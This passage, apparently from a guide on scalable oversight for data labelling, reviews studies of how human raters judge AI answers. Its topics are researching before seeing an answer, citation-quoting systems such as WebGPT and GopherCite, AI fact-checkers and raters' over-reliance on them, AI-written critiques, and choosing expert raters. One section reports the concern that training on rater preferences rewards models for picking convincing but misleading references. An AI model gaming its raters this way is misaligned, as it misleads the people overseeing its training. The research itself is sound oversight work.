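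In the experiment's second task, people working with the model had five minutes to answer questions about a long story, and they scored 77%. The number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy on this task. Participants couldn't have known the answers in advance, so the simple explanation doesn't apply. They had the story, and they used the model to find passages they could then check.

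Before their main study, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Bowman's, with questions chosen so that participants would know few of the answers. They had 192 people discuss four questions each with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. The rest first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, and scored 73%.

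On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, the stated confidence of people who had read both arguments was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### Setting up the task

These results suggest that raters should research the question before they see the answer. Recording a first impression is not enough, since all 106 participants did that and it did not protect them. The evidence for researching first comes mainly from the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer. Bowman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people did worse if an AI gave its answer and reasons before they had tried the problem.

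The potential benefit is large. Suppose a rater who has only searched is right 73% of the time on two-option questions, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their answers will match on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those matching answers will be correct. On the remaining 38%, the model will be right only about half the time, so a project can send those questions to an expert. In practice, some questions are hard for both people and models, so the real figures, which a pilot can measure, will be less favourable.

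If raters must see the answer first, the project can ask them to look for evidence against it. The experiment with two arguments gives this some support, although its participants were given the opposing case rather than having to find it. The failure of the guidelines is a reason not to let the model that wrote the answer direct the search. Resnick and colleagues required a link to the best evidence either way, which at least ensures that raters search and lets the project see what they relied on. Raters could also take their search terms from the question rather than the answer, though none of these experiments tested this. Someone who searches for an inhibitor that "binds only the enzyme–substrate complex" is likely to find the word "uncompetitive".

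There is little evidence about how much time to give raters to search. Participants in the medical study gained four points in 12 minutes, but nobody compared that with five minutes or an hour on the same questions. In their first wave, Recchia and colleagues told people who finished early to spend the remaining time checking other claims in the AI's answer. In the second, people could stop once they were as sure as they could be, or continue past 20 minutes, which few did. A project could try two time limits in its pilot and compare the false positive rates, since paying for longer searches makes sense only if raters catch more wrong answers.

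A "cannot tell" option is sensible for raters like the participant who sided with the AI without understanding the question, but it won't do much by itself. Resnick and colleagues let workers say that they didn't have enough information, and workers did so for less than 3% of ratings, whether or not they had searched. Bonuses can discourage its use further. If each correct answer earns $15, a blind guess between two options is worth $7.50 on average, so a rater who chooses "cannot tell" loses money on average unless the project pays at least $7.50 for that response.

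Finally, a project has to decide whether raters may use chatbots. A complete ban may reduce accuracy. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, people checked claims more accurately with OpenAI's GPT-4o than with a search engine, and did best with both. On claims that predated the model's training cutoff, GPT-4o alone scored 78%. People who used it scored between 79% and 85%, depending on their education, and people who also had web results scored up to 88%.

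But GPT-4o had not written those claims. A rater who asks a chatbot about an answer from the same model or a closely related one may get the same mistake again and mistake it for independent confirmation. If a project allows chatbots, it should choose one from a different developer and save the conversations. A project that bans chatbots needs a way to check that raters comply, such as the screen recordings that Recchia and colleagues required. The ban should also cover the AI-written summaries that many search engines now place above their results, because a rater can read one without opening a chatbot.

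## Requiring answers to quote their sources

Another way to help raters is to have the model search for sources and quote the passages it relied on. Raters can then judge whether those passages support the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with a system called WebGPT.

### How WebGPT worked

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it operated by writing commands. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or look for a phrase on a page. It could also quote an extract, which the program saved with the page's title and domain. After at most 100 commands, the model stopped browsing and wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations.

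The model first learned to browse by imitating contractors, who used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a rater saw two answers to a question, each with its quotations, and said which was better. They fitted a reward model to about 16,000 of these and kept the rest to test it. The strongest version of WebGPT used best-of-N sampling with 64 attempts per question.

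Raters preferred these answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. They preferred the answer chosen as the best of 64 to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time. The researchers also removed the citations and asked new raters to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted ones on Reddit. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, though none of these figures measures how many of the answers were true.

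Most of the 56 contractors who supplied the data had a degree, and each comparison took them about ten minutes. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, then marked how well the references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The instructions for choosing the better answer were to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the main question.

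For most of the project, however, raters could skip everything except the final choice in nine out of ten comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model only on that choice. They tried adding some of the more detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve the model's accuracy.

Two raters agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Nakano and colleagues expected references to make raters more consistent, but there is no comparable figure for raters who judged the same answers without references. They found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. WebGPT's errors were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources, which a rater can catch only by reading the quotation closely.

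### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which gave raters a simpler task. Each answer was a short claim with a single quotation, which the software could force the model to copy word for word from a page found through Google. Raters judged whether the claim was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole claim was true. If they needed any other information to be convinced, the answer counted as unsupported. They were not allowed to look anything up.

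The researchers chose their raters with a test. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time joined the pool. A test like this selects people who apply the instructions as the researchers do, but it can't show whether they would notice a scientific error that the researchers had missed.

Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on a set of short factual questions, and 67% on questions from the same Reddit forum that WebGPT used. Each set had only about 120 questions. The system could decline to answer when its reward model gave a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the remaining answers rose to roughly 90% and 80%.

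### Supported but wrong

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Other raters saw the claims without the quotations, alongside a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful. Even if all the truthful answers were among the supported ones, only 38% of the supported answers would be truthful.

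Some of these failures are rather artificial. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. The questions were also designed to provoke errors, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary ones.

Menick and colleagues point out that some true answers have no source to quote. Few people have written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must provide a quotation is more likely to give the false answer. Quotations are also hard to find for statements that something has never happened and for claims that combine several sources.

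WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true. One possible reason is that its raters had to consider whether a source was trustworthy, while GopherCite's raters were told to assume Wikipedia was always right. The two systems differed in many other ways, though, and WebGPT also quoted some very poor sources. For example, when asked whether a wish will come true if you dream about it, it replied that the power of thought can make this happen.

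In science, an answer can be wrong even if all its sources are good. Suppose a model answers the question about the enzyme inhibitor in three sentences, each with a citation:

1. The inhibitor binds the enzyme–substrate complex.
2. A noncompetitive inhibitor, which binds this complex, lowers Vmax and leaves Km unchanged.
3. At twice its inhibition constant, such an inhibitor lowers Vmax threefold.

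All three sentences are true, and a textbook would support the second and third. The answer is still wrong because it relies on the false, unstated assumption that the inhibitor in the question is noncompetitive. A rater who checks the sentences one by one will approve them all.

The correct answer could even do worse than the wrong one under GopherCite's rules. A source may state explicitly that Km is unchanged in noncompetitive inhibition. A source for the correct answer is more likely to give a general formula, and the rater has to substitute 2 into it to find that Km falls threefold. A strict rater might decide that the quotation alone does not establish this and mark the correct answer as unsupported.

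### Rewarding convincing references

Nakano and colleagues also criticised their own method because training on raters' choices encourages a model to select references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

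Choosing the best of many answers makes this more likely. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a question rest on a page that is persuasive but misleading. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

If raters like such pages, the reward model will tend to give that attempt a high score, and users will often see it.

Later studies have examined whether raters prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a website of the same name, where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. The study used a Bradley–Terry model with added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an advantage of one unit on the study's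 normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55% if the two answers are otherwise equal.

For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so users favoured both almost equally. Many of the irrelevant pages were on a related topic, or said something slightly different from the claim. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

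This fits the objection well, but the result is only a correlation, and an answer with more citations may also contain more useful information. The voters were also ordinary users choosing the answer they liked, whereas WebGPT's raters had instructions to examine the references. Search Arena is better evidence of what happens when raters see citations but aren't required to check them.

Researchers seem to be more discerning about citations. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for questions about the scientific literature and collected over 20,000 votes, many from researchers they had recruited and trained. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones, and the number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because on SciArena both models worked from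 the same retrieved papers and the site standardized the format of their answers.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for the answers' length, content and variety of sources. More citations made an answer slightly less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, while a wider variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. Voters on another platform preferred more citations. According to *OmniScientist* (2025), when people compared two AI-written literature reviews and one had far fewer citations than the other, the number of citations was almost decisive. That may be a sensible preference, since a review with five references has probably missed a lot.

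These studies suggest that training a model on ordinary users' votes would do little to stop it from citing irrelevant references. They don't show that models learn to choose misleading ones, because none of the studies trained a model on the votes.

### How often citations support their claims

Raters need to check whether an AI's citations support its claims, because many do not. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested citations in research reports by 14 models. A program extracted each claim and its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims.

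The gap between relevance and support matters most for raters. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A rater who checked only that each page was on topic would approve nearly half of the citations by mistake.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine.

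Their test was strict, however. A citation failed if the judging model was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests have produced different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the first benchmark, so harder questions probably don't explain the whole difference. Newer models may also do better. A project should measure the rate for its own model, using the same definition of support it gives its raters.

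Even when a high percentage of citations support their claims, many answers will contain at least one that doesn't. Answers on Search Arena had about six citations on average. If each citation has a 94% chance of supporting its claim and the errors are independent, all six will do so in 69% of answers. If the chance is 77%, all six will do so in only 21%.

### Checking an answer's citations

A project can turn these findings into a procedure for raters:

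1. Split the answer into separate claims, and set aside any that need no citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in AI research systems, filters sentences in this way before checking them. The list should include the final conclusion and any unstated step that connects a source to the question.
2. Open the source and read the text around the quoted passage. Note what substance, species or conditions it describes, and whether they match those in the question.
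3. Mark the source as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting for each claim. If it supports only half of a claim, split the claim in two. If the page won't open, record that separately.
4. Judge the quality of the source. A genuine study can still mislead if, in an example from Menick and colleagues, several others failed to replicate it. For important claims, the rater should look for a recent review or for evidence on the other side.
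5. Decide whether the supported claims, taken together, answer the question, or choose "cannot tell".

The first step is the one that could catch the error about the enzyme. Once the rater has written down "this inhibitor is noncompetitive" as a claim, they can look up the definition and find that a noncompetitive inhibitor also binds the free enzyme, which the question says this one doesn't do. Finding the unstated step may take some knowledge of the field, so it is better to require the model to state it.

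Before a rater sees an answer, software can test its links, which will expose some invented references, and confirm that quotations match the page word for word. It can also find citation numbers with no entry in the reference list. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, Hou and colleagues found that answers with more mismatches of this kind were less likely to win. They warn that even experts take shortcuts when judging citations, and recommend giving raters explicit criteria and tools that show the relevant passages.

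The project's pilot should include some answers that experts know are wrong even though every citation checks out. The share of these that raters accept in the fifth step will show how far the project can treat "supported" as a sign that an answer is correct.

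## Giving raters evidence gathered by an AI fact-checker

An answer's citations show raters only the sources the model selected. A project can instead use a second AI system, a fact-checker, to search the web and collect evidence about the answer. Raters then don't have to do the search, and the fact-checker may find pages that contradict the answer. But the fact-checker also produces its own verdict, and the project has to decide whether to show it to raters.

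### The checker and the raters

The most detailed test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers the company's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three people from a group trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

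The fact-checker was a version of the Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which the researchers had trained on examples written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, which software compared word for word with the search results.
4. Explain what the evidence implies for each claim.
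5. Rate each claim, then the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The most common rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, for example, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

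In the first wave, 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, judged the sentences without the checker's help. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. A single rater agreed with the gold label 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of five or six raters per sentence agreed with it 80.6% of the time, although an appendix lists 84.7% for the same vote. The AI alone agreed with it 87.7% of the time.

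These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Raters who admitted ignorance therefore lowered the score as much as raters who were fooled. The researchers also didn't report what share of the sentences were accurate, so readers can't compare the figures with the accept-everything baseline or calculate the false positive rate.

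### Routing by confidence

Raters can still be useful when the AI is more accurate than they are overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI did much worse when its confidence was low, and the raters' accuracy fell less on the same sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and the raters' majority vote scored 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

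The gain is small because it comes from so few sentences:

$$280 \times (0.713 - 0.605) \approx 30 \text{ more correct verdicts}, \qquad \frac{30}{1918} \approx 1.6\%$$

Routing also does not catch errors the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 that no rater judged. Even if raters had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

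The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

Routing by the AI's confidence could work less well in specialist science. Confidence here measures how consistently the AI gives the same verdict, and a model that mistakes the enzyme inhibitor for a noncompetitive one may do so in all 50 runs. Routing also requires people who are more accurate than the AI on sentences where its confidence is low. Non-specialists are unlikely to be more accurate on questions as hard as those in GPQA, so experts should check the low-confidence answers to such questions.

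### Evidence, reasoning or a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help people judge the 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. They divided a pool of Prolific raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on these 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

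| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved accuracy where the AI was right, without reducing it where the AI was wrong. This is surprising because the AI was less accurate than these raters' majority vote on the same sentences. However, it could still find useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

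Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them much worse when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the items the assistant gets wrong. It happened even though the interface warned raters in several places that the information could mislead them. Showing the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance.

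One of the paper's examples shows what a rater can miss by reading only the checker's reasoning. The checker is assessing the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. In its summary, it concludes that the claim is accurate because 100 grams contain 58.8 mg and adults need 40 mg a day. But the first quotation below the summary gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams for fresh strawberries. At the low end, 100 grams would provide an eighth of the daily requirement. The conclusion may still be reasonable, but a rater who skips the quotations won't know about the lower figures.

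If the accuracies in the table's last two columns stay the same as the checker improves, showing verdicts would be the best option only when the checker is right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, raters would be more accurate with quotations than with verdicts, and above it, the checker alone would be more accurate than individual raters who saw its verdicts.

Two weaker forms of help made little difference. Raters who saw search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, and they took the longest of any group. Raters who saw the checker argue both for and against a sentence scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group. These raters had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers hadn't trained the checker to argue both sides.

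A bonus for accuracy didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters did somewhat better with the bonus than without it, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

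### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to combine evidence with voting, so they repeated the quotation experiment and let earlier participants return. The majority vote was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences. When they used these verdicts for the uncertain sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, the best result in the study.

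Routing with raters who saw the AI fact-checker's evidence scored two points higher than routing with unaided raters. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the raters had gained experience by the time they saw the evidence, so the difference combines the effects of evidence and practice.

A later wave separated the two by running groups with and without help at the same time. Unaided individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%.

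Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, including work on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Some weaker raters may also have left the pool. Either way, help that benefits new raters may do nothing for experienced ones, and a verdict that does little harm to the average score at first may lower it later.

It isn't clear how far this applies to specialist science. The sentences came from ordinary conversations, and checking them mostly gives raters practice at searching and reading carefully, which would not teach them what an uncompetitive inhibitor does. Non-specialists might therefore need help for longer, but they would also be less able to notice when a quotation was about the wrong inhibitor.

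The gold labels are another limitation because they came from careful fact-checkers rather than experts in each subject. If a misleading page looked convincing, the fact-checkers could have made the same mistake as the raters, and the experiment would have counted that mistake as a correct verdict. Misleading evidence on a question about enzymes, for example, could then look helpful.

### Passages against explanations

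An earlier experiment found a similar difference between showing evidence and showing conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to be hard to verify, and half of them were true. An early version of ChatGPT wrote the explanations used in the experiment from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages.

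People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the passages and 74% for those who read an explanation. The two kinds of help look equally good until the results are divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
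| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations cut the time per claim from about 2.5 minutes to one, which saves money for a project that pays by the hour. But the explanations were right 78% of the time, and people who read them were less accurate than that. Readers also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. When they did, it was often because the explanation contradicted itself, which a better model's explanations would do less often.

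Giving people the passages as well did not solve the problem. People who had both took slightly longer than people with passages alone, so they were probably reading the passages, but they did no better overall. With only 16 people per group, small differences in the table mean little, though the fall from 49% to 35% is consistent with the over-reliance in the larger DeepMind study.

A more recent experiment found less harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The AI was wrong half the time. Participants accepted 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and written explanations made no significant difference to either rate.

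The design may explain why. Every participant could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and nearly everyone opened at least one. "Do more research" was also an easy way to reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. The study had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the advice made people worse at judging the claims the AI got wrong.

Explanations reduced how much evidence people looked at. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign that an unnamed source was reliable. Statistics are a poor guide to reliability for scientific answers, because a misleading source may contain plenty of them.

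Letting two AI advisers argue may work better than the DeepMind result suggests. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question them. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

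That comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it was wrong half the time by design. The study's detailed results imply that people were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce higher average accuracy than the debate. Debate is therefore more attractive for questions on which the AI is unreliable, if raters have time for it, as these sessions took about 11 minutes each.

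### AI-written critiques

A checker can also give raters a critique, which lists possible faults in an answer. Critiques resemble the reasoning that caused over-reliance, but each listed fault points the rater to something specific that they may be able to check.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to write summaries of stories and articles and plant a well-hidden flaw in each. Other raters found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw critiques written by a model. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the raters' criticisms valid when raters worked alone and 71% when they had help, so raters were not simply accepting more bad criticisms. But the raters had the original text in front of them and could check whether a criticism was fair, which a non-specialist often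 can't do with a criticism about enzymes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and used these bugs to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out its mistakes.

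The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who re-examined "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6% of cases. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique could lead contractors to lower a rating unfairly.

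A test on climate questions came closer to scientific labelling. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, hired raters with a relevant education and gave them critiques written by GPT-4. The critiques of accuracy, completeness and similar qualities quoted passages from Wikipedia. Raters who had this help found more problems, but the researchers concluded that it also influenced them in ways other than improving their judgement.

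The researchers looked for evidence by asking GPT-4 for a Wikipedia article that supported the answer, a weakness that other projects should avoid. Such a search could easily return the passage on noncompetitive inhibition to support the wrong answer about the enzyme. GPT-4 had also written some of the answers, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

Newer models can write useful criticisms of specialist research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and three AI models. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

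But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, often because they did not understand a particular subfield's methods. A non-specialist would struggle to recognize those mistakes. Pairs of AI reviewers also raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

The scientists in that study already knew enough to reject a bad criticism, but even experts may be swayed. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate experts who had worked with an AI assistant praised its ability to find evidence, but 31% agreed that its draft had anchored their thinking, and none fully trusted it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a randomized trial that would measure such effects directly.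 Fifty students will review scientific work, and some will then receive AI feedback. The trial will measure how often the feedback helps them find major problems and how often it changes a sound judgement into a wrong one.

### Setting up the help

For non-specialists, the best-supported choice is to show quotations with links and hide the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The quoted text should appear beside the answer. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked source links, while most of their own participants opened the evidence on the screen.

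The checker should look for evidence both for and against each claim, and should preferably come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer. It should also identify unstated assumptions, such as the one behind the wrong enzyme answer, and search for evidence on each as a separate claim, so that raters don't have to spot them.

Raters can record a verdict before they see the fact-checker's evidence. *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 project on labelling text, reveals the model's output only after annotators have made their own judgement, to reduce anchoring. Recchia and colleagues' experiment suggests that a first impression offers little protection against anchoring by itself. The main value of recording a verdict first is that a labelling project can count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

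Critiques are safest when a rater can check them on the screen, such as those that point out a contradiction within the answer or a misquoted source. A critique that depends on knowledge of the field should go to an expert, since a non-specialist can only accept or reject it without being able to check it.

A project that uses the AI's confidence to decide which answers go to human raters should choose the confidence threshold on one set of gold-labelled answers and test it on another. It should also have experts check a random sample of the answers the AI was confident about. At the error rate in the DeepMind study, 200 such answers would contain about 15 mistakes that no rater would otherwise have seen.

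Finally, some raters should always work without the fact-checker's evidence, on the same kinds of answers and at the same time as the others. If raters with the evidence stop doing better than those without it, the project can withdraw it. If they start doing worse than those without it on answers that the checker gets wrong, the project should withdraw it at once.

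## Choosing expert raters and checking their labels

Some answers need a rater who knows the field, however much evidence a project gives its non-expert raters. Projects send these answers to an expert, and often use the same expert's verdicts as gold labels for scoring the other raters. Both uses assume that the expert knows the specific topic of each question, which a degree in the subject doesn't guarantee.

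### Who counts as an expert

The eight chemists in *ChemExplain* scored between 68.3% and 80.0%, with an average of 73.3%. One of them, a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, scored 71.7%. He also marked which of the 600 questions fell outside his main research area. The table compares his accuracy on questions inside and outside that area with that of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

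| | Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside his area | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his area | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |

Every question was about chemistry and had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Outside his area, this experienced chemist's score was closer to 25% than to his score within it. If a project had hired him as "a chemistry expert" and used his verdicts as gold labels, the labels would have been excellent for some questions and very poor for others.

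The gap may be smaller than it looks. The chemist decided which questions were in his area while working through them, and people may be more willing to call a question outside their area when they find it hard. The researchers also analysed only one chemist in this way. But even a gap half this size would matter more than most differences between chemists.

Expertise is therefore best defined relative to a particular question. A reasonable test is whether the person could have answered the question without seeing the answers they will judge. For the enzyme question, a student who has just finished a course in enzyme kinetics passes this test, but a professor of polymer chemistry may not. A near-expert knows the field of the question, while a deep expert knows its exact topic, usually from their own research.

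Credentials are a useful first filter, but a project has to check them. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge answers to patients' questions for *CQA-EVAL*. They asked for medical credentials and verified them as well as they could, but warn that some may have been outdated, exaggerated or false. They also ran two pilots in which candidates had to explain ratings that differed widely from other people's. Explanations are harder to fake than certificates, and they show whether a candidate has misunderstood the instructions or the medicine.

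Raters can have genuine credentials but in the wrong specialty. The patients' questions were about primary care, while the physicians' specialties included pathology, radiology and surgery. A surgeon knows far more about blood pressure tablets than a layperson, but may not know the current advice on them.

The next filter is a screening set of answers whose correctness the project has already established. It should cover the topics the candidate will work on and include enough wrong answers that nobody can pass by approving everything. It also needs to be longer than most people would guess. Suppose a project uses 20 answers and requires 16 correct verdicts. A candidate with 65% long-run accuracy has about a 12% chance of passing, and one with 85% accuracy has about a 17% chance of failing. With 40 answers and the same 80% pass mark, those chances fall to about 3% and 14%.

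The verdicts in the screening set should come from several specialists or from a reliable source that candidates haven't seen. If the project's own staff supply the verdicts, the test will select people who share the staff's mistakes. GopherCite's entry test had the same risk.

A third method is to have experts judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked each expert for five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Someone who writes such a question already knows what a good answer has to contain. But these questions are not a random sample of what users ask, and often nobody else on the project can check the writer's judgement. They are better for testing a model at the edge of a field than for labelling in bulk.

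### What changes when experts do the labelling

The most direct way to measure the value of experts is to have experts and non-specialists label the same answers and compare their labels. Few studies have done this. Shekar's medical experiment comes close, since physicians and members of the public rated the same AI answers. The public called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid.

Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) provide a partial comparison for science in *ReproHum #0033-05*. They repeated a 2022 study by August and colleagues, in which two people checked 300 AI-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. In the repeat, two doctoral students in psychology checked the same definitions and could search the web when unsure. Two medical students then checked the 174 medical definitions, and a physics student and a physicist with a PhD checked the 42 physics definitions.

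They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For 24% of the definitions, the psychology students disagreed about whether there was an error. On average, they found errors in about 66% of the definitions, and two people marking that many at random would disagree on about 45%. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.24/0.45, or 0.47.

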